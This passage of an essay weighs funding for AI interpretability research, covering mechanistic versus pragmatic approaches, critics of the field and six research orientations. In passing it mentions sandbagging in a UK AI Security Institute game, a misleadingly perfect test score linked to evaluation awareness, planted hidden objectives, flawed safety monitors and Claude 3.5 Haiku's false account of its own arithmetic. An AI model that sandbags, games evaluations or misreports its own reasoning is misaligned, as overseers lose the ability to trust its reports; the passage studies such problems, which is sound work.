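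In the debate over superposition, Cammarata says he knows of only one published circuit in which a network spreads a concept over unrelated neurons and later parts of the network read it back. Finding several such circuits in modern models would seriously weaken his case. To strengthen it, he and his colleagues would have to use their descriptions of neurons to predict how a model behaves on new kinds of input, ideally including failures nobody has seen yet.

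### Can practical tests crowd out understanding?

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, accepts that practical results matter but thinks DeepMind's approach will select the wrong research. A project can be judged by whether it reveals something true about how a model works, or by whether it improves a measured result such as lie detection. A project that tries to do both has to compete against simpler methods that avoid the extra work of dealing with a model's internals. Over time, the projects that survive will be those that outperformed the simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned much from them.

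Natural language autoencoders are yogesh's main example. Their descriptions do not explain the model's computation, because nobody can trace them to particular parts of an activation. The descriptions also contain false claims, which make the autoencoders risky as safety monitors. He recommends that researchers commit either to understanding models or to improving a chosen result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to find faulty training data during a real audit, so the example is weaker than it looks. A tool that suggests good hypotheses can help people understand a model even if it is not itself an explanation.

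Nanda, Engels and colleagues also point out that a task can measure understanding directly. Researchers can use an explanation to make a surprising prediction and see whether it comes true, or look for a model's hidden objective without being told what it is. Such tasks avoid much of the trap, as long as funders do not also require the explanation to outperform a simple probe.

Planning research around its expected effects does not help with discoveries whose uses nobody can foresee. A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work this way, least of all around effects within ten years. The team concedes that basic science may produce the most important breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They still want more researchers to do practical work, because they think curiosity already draws too many people to basic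 science.

### Critics of mechanistic interpretability

Some researchers would give little money to the search for mechanisms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made this case in their 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of work have produced little insight into how AI systems behave because the work rests on a mistaken belief that such complex systems can be reduced to simple mechanisms. A model may occupy a terabyte of memory, so any account of it short enough for a person to follow would have to leave out nearly everything.

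They would rather study models from the top down, starting with patterns across many activations that correspond to something like honesty. This is close to what practical researchers already do when they train a probe or subtract a direction for evaluation awareness. The disagreement is mainly about whether to continue detailed work on neurons and circuits. In a comment on DeepMind's post, Hendrycks welcomed the change of direction but said the disappointing outcome had been foreseeable. He added that the field should ask why one approach had dominated for so long.

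The argument about size is strong against explanations that a person has to understand in full. It is much weaker against ARC's plan, in which an explanation can be as large as the network and only an algorithm has to use it. Partial explanations can still be useful, since people can learn why a model answered in Russian without understanding the rest of the model.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has objected more to how the field tests its work. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts he began in 2023, he argued that researchers relied too much on toy problems, hand-picked examples and their own sense that an explanation was convincing. He wanted them to show that engineers could use their tools to find and fix flaws, and that the tools could compete with other methods. Casper commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and its insistence on simple baselines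 addresses much of his criticism.

By that standard, the record is mixed. Examining Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals showed that its perfect test score was misleading, but in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, retraining the models worked better than any interpretability tool. Better evidence would come from repeated contests between two teams with equal time and money, only one of which could examine the models' internals. If that team regularly found real flaws that the other missed, critics would have good reason to reconsider, as would supporters if it regularly found no more than the other team.

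### Six directions for research

A funder has more than two options. Barez and colleagues divide the field into six research orientations with different goals, assumptions and trade-offs. The examples here illustrate the kind of work each could include:

| Orientation | Aim | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic | Improve safety, measured on proxy tasks | DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests |
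| Ambitious | Understand a model's mechanisms completely | ARC's account of a network with 10 weights |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Watching the modular addition circuit form during training |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour | Tracing answers in Russian to faulty training examples |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | Asking Claude 3.5 Haiku how it added two numbers |
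| Automated | Use automation to make discoveries at scale | AI agents searching for a planted objective |

Practical and ambitious aims can be combined. Automated research could serve either, and it could change the choice between them. When people needed a day to explain one small circuit, explaining a whole model was impractical. Agents that did the same work reliably for a few cents would make it far more realistic. Checking their explanations might then become the main problem, because a plausible explanation can be false, as Haiku's account of its own arithmetic was. Barez and colleagues discuss how to validate models' reports about themselves and what safeguards automated research needs.

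### What this means for public money

If companies are leaving long-term research, governments have more reason to fund it. But the researchers leaving it know the subject well and have better access to advanced models than almost anyone else, so their decision may be a sign that the research is unpromising.

Anthropic needs to monitor its models and investigate incidents now, but that is little evidence about the value of a complete explanation in ten years. DeepMind's disappointment with autoencoders is evidence against that method. DeepMind also believes that very powerful AI may arrive soon, which is a reason to doubt the value of any slow research, whoever funds it. A government that shares this belief should spend less on long-term work than one that expects to have decades.

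Companies also have not abandoned ambitious work altogether. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. But Goodfire's researchers might face the same pressure to solve immediate problems if a large developer bought the company.

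On balance, the underinvestment argument is now stronger for long-term research than for practical tools. Companies have their own reasons to build monitors that will work within 18 months, and AI Forge's 12-month projects cover much the same period. A public programme lasting five years or more would add something different. It could begin with very small networks, which universities can afford to study, although DeepMind's team is wary of such work because the results may not carry over to advanced systems.

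Such a programme would still need a way to recognise failure. The funder could judge it by whether researchers can use an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs, estimate a network's accuracy from its weights or prove a useful bound, and whether they can do so for larger networks each year. The explanation would not have to beat a probe this year. If researchers were still limited to networks with a few hundred weights after five years, the funder should move the money elsewhere. A research lead at a company with a release due in three months should probably start with the prompt, the written reasoning and a probe instead.
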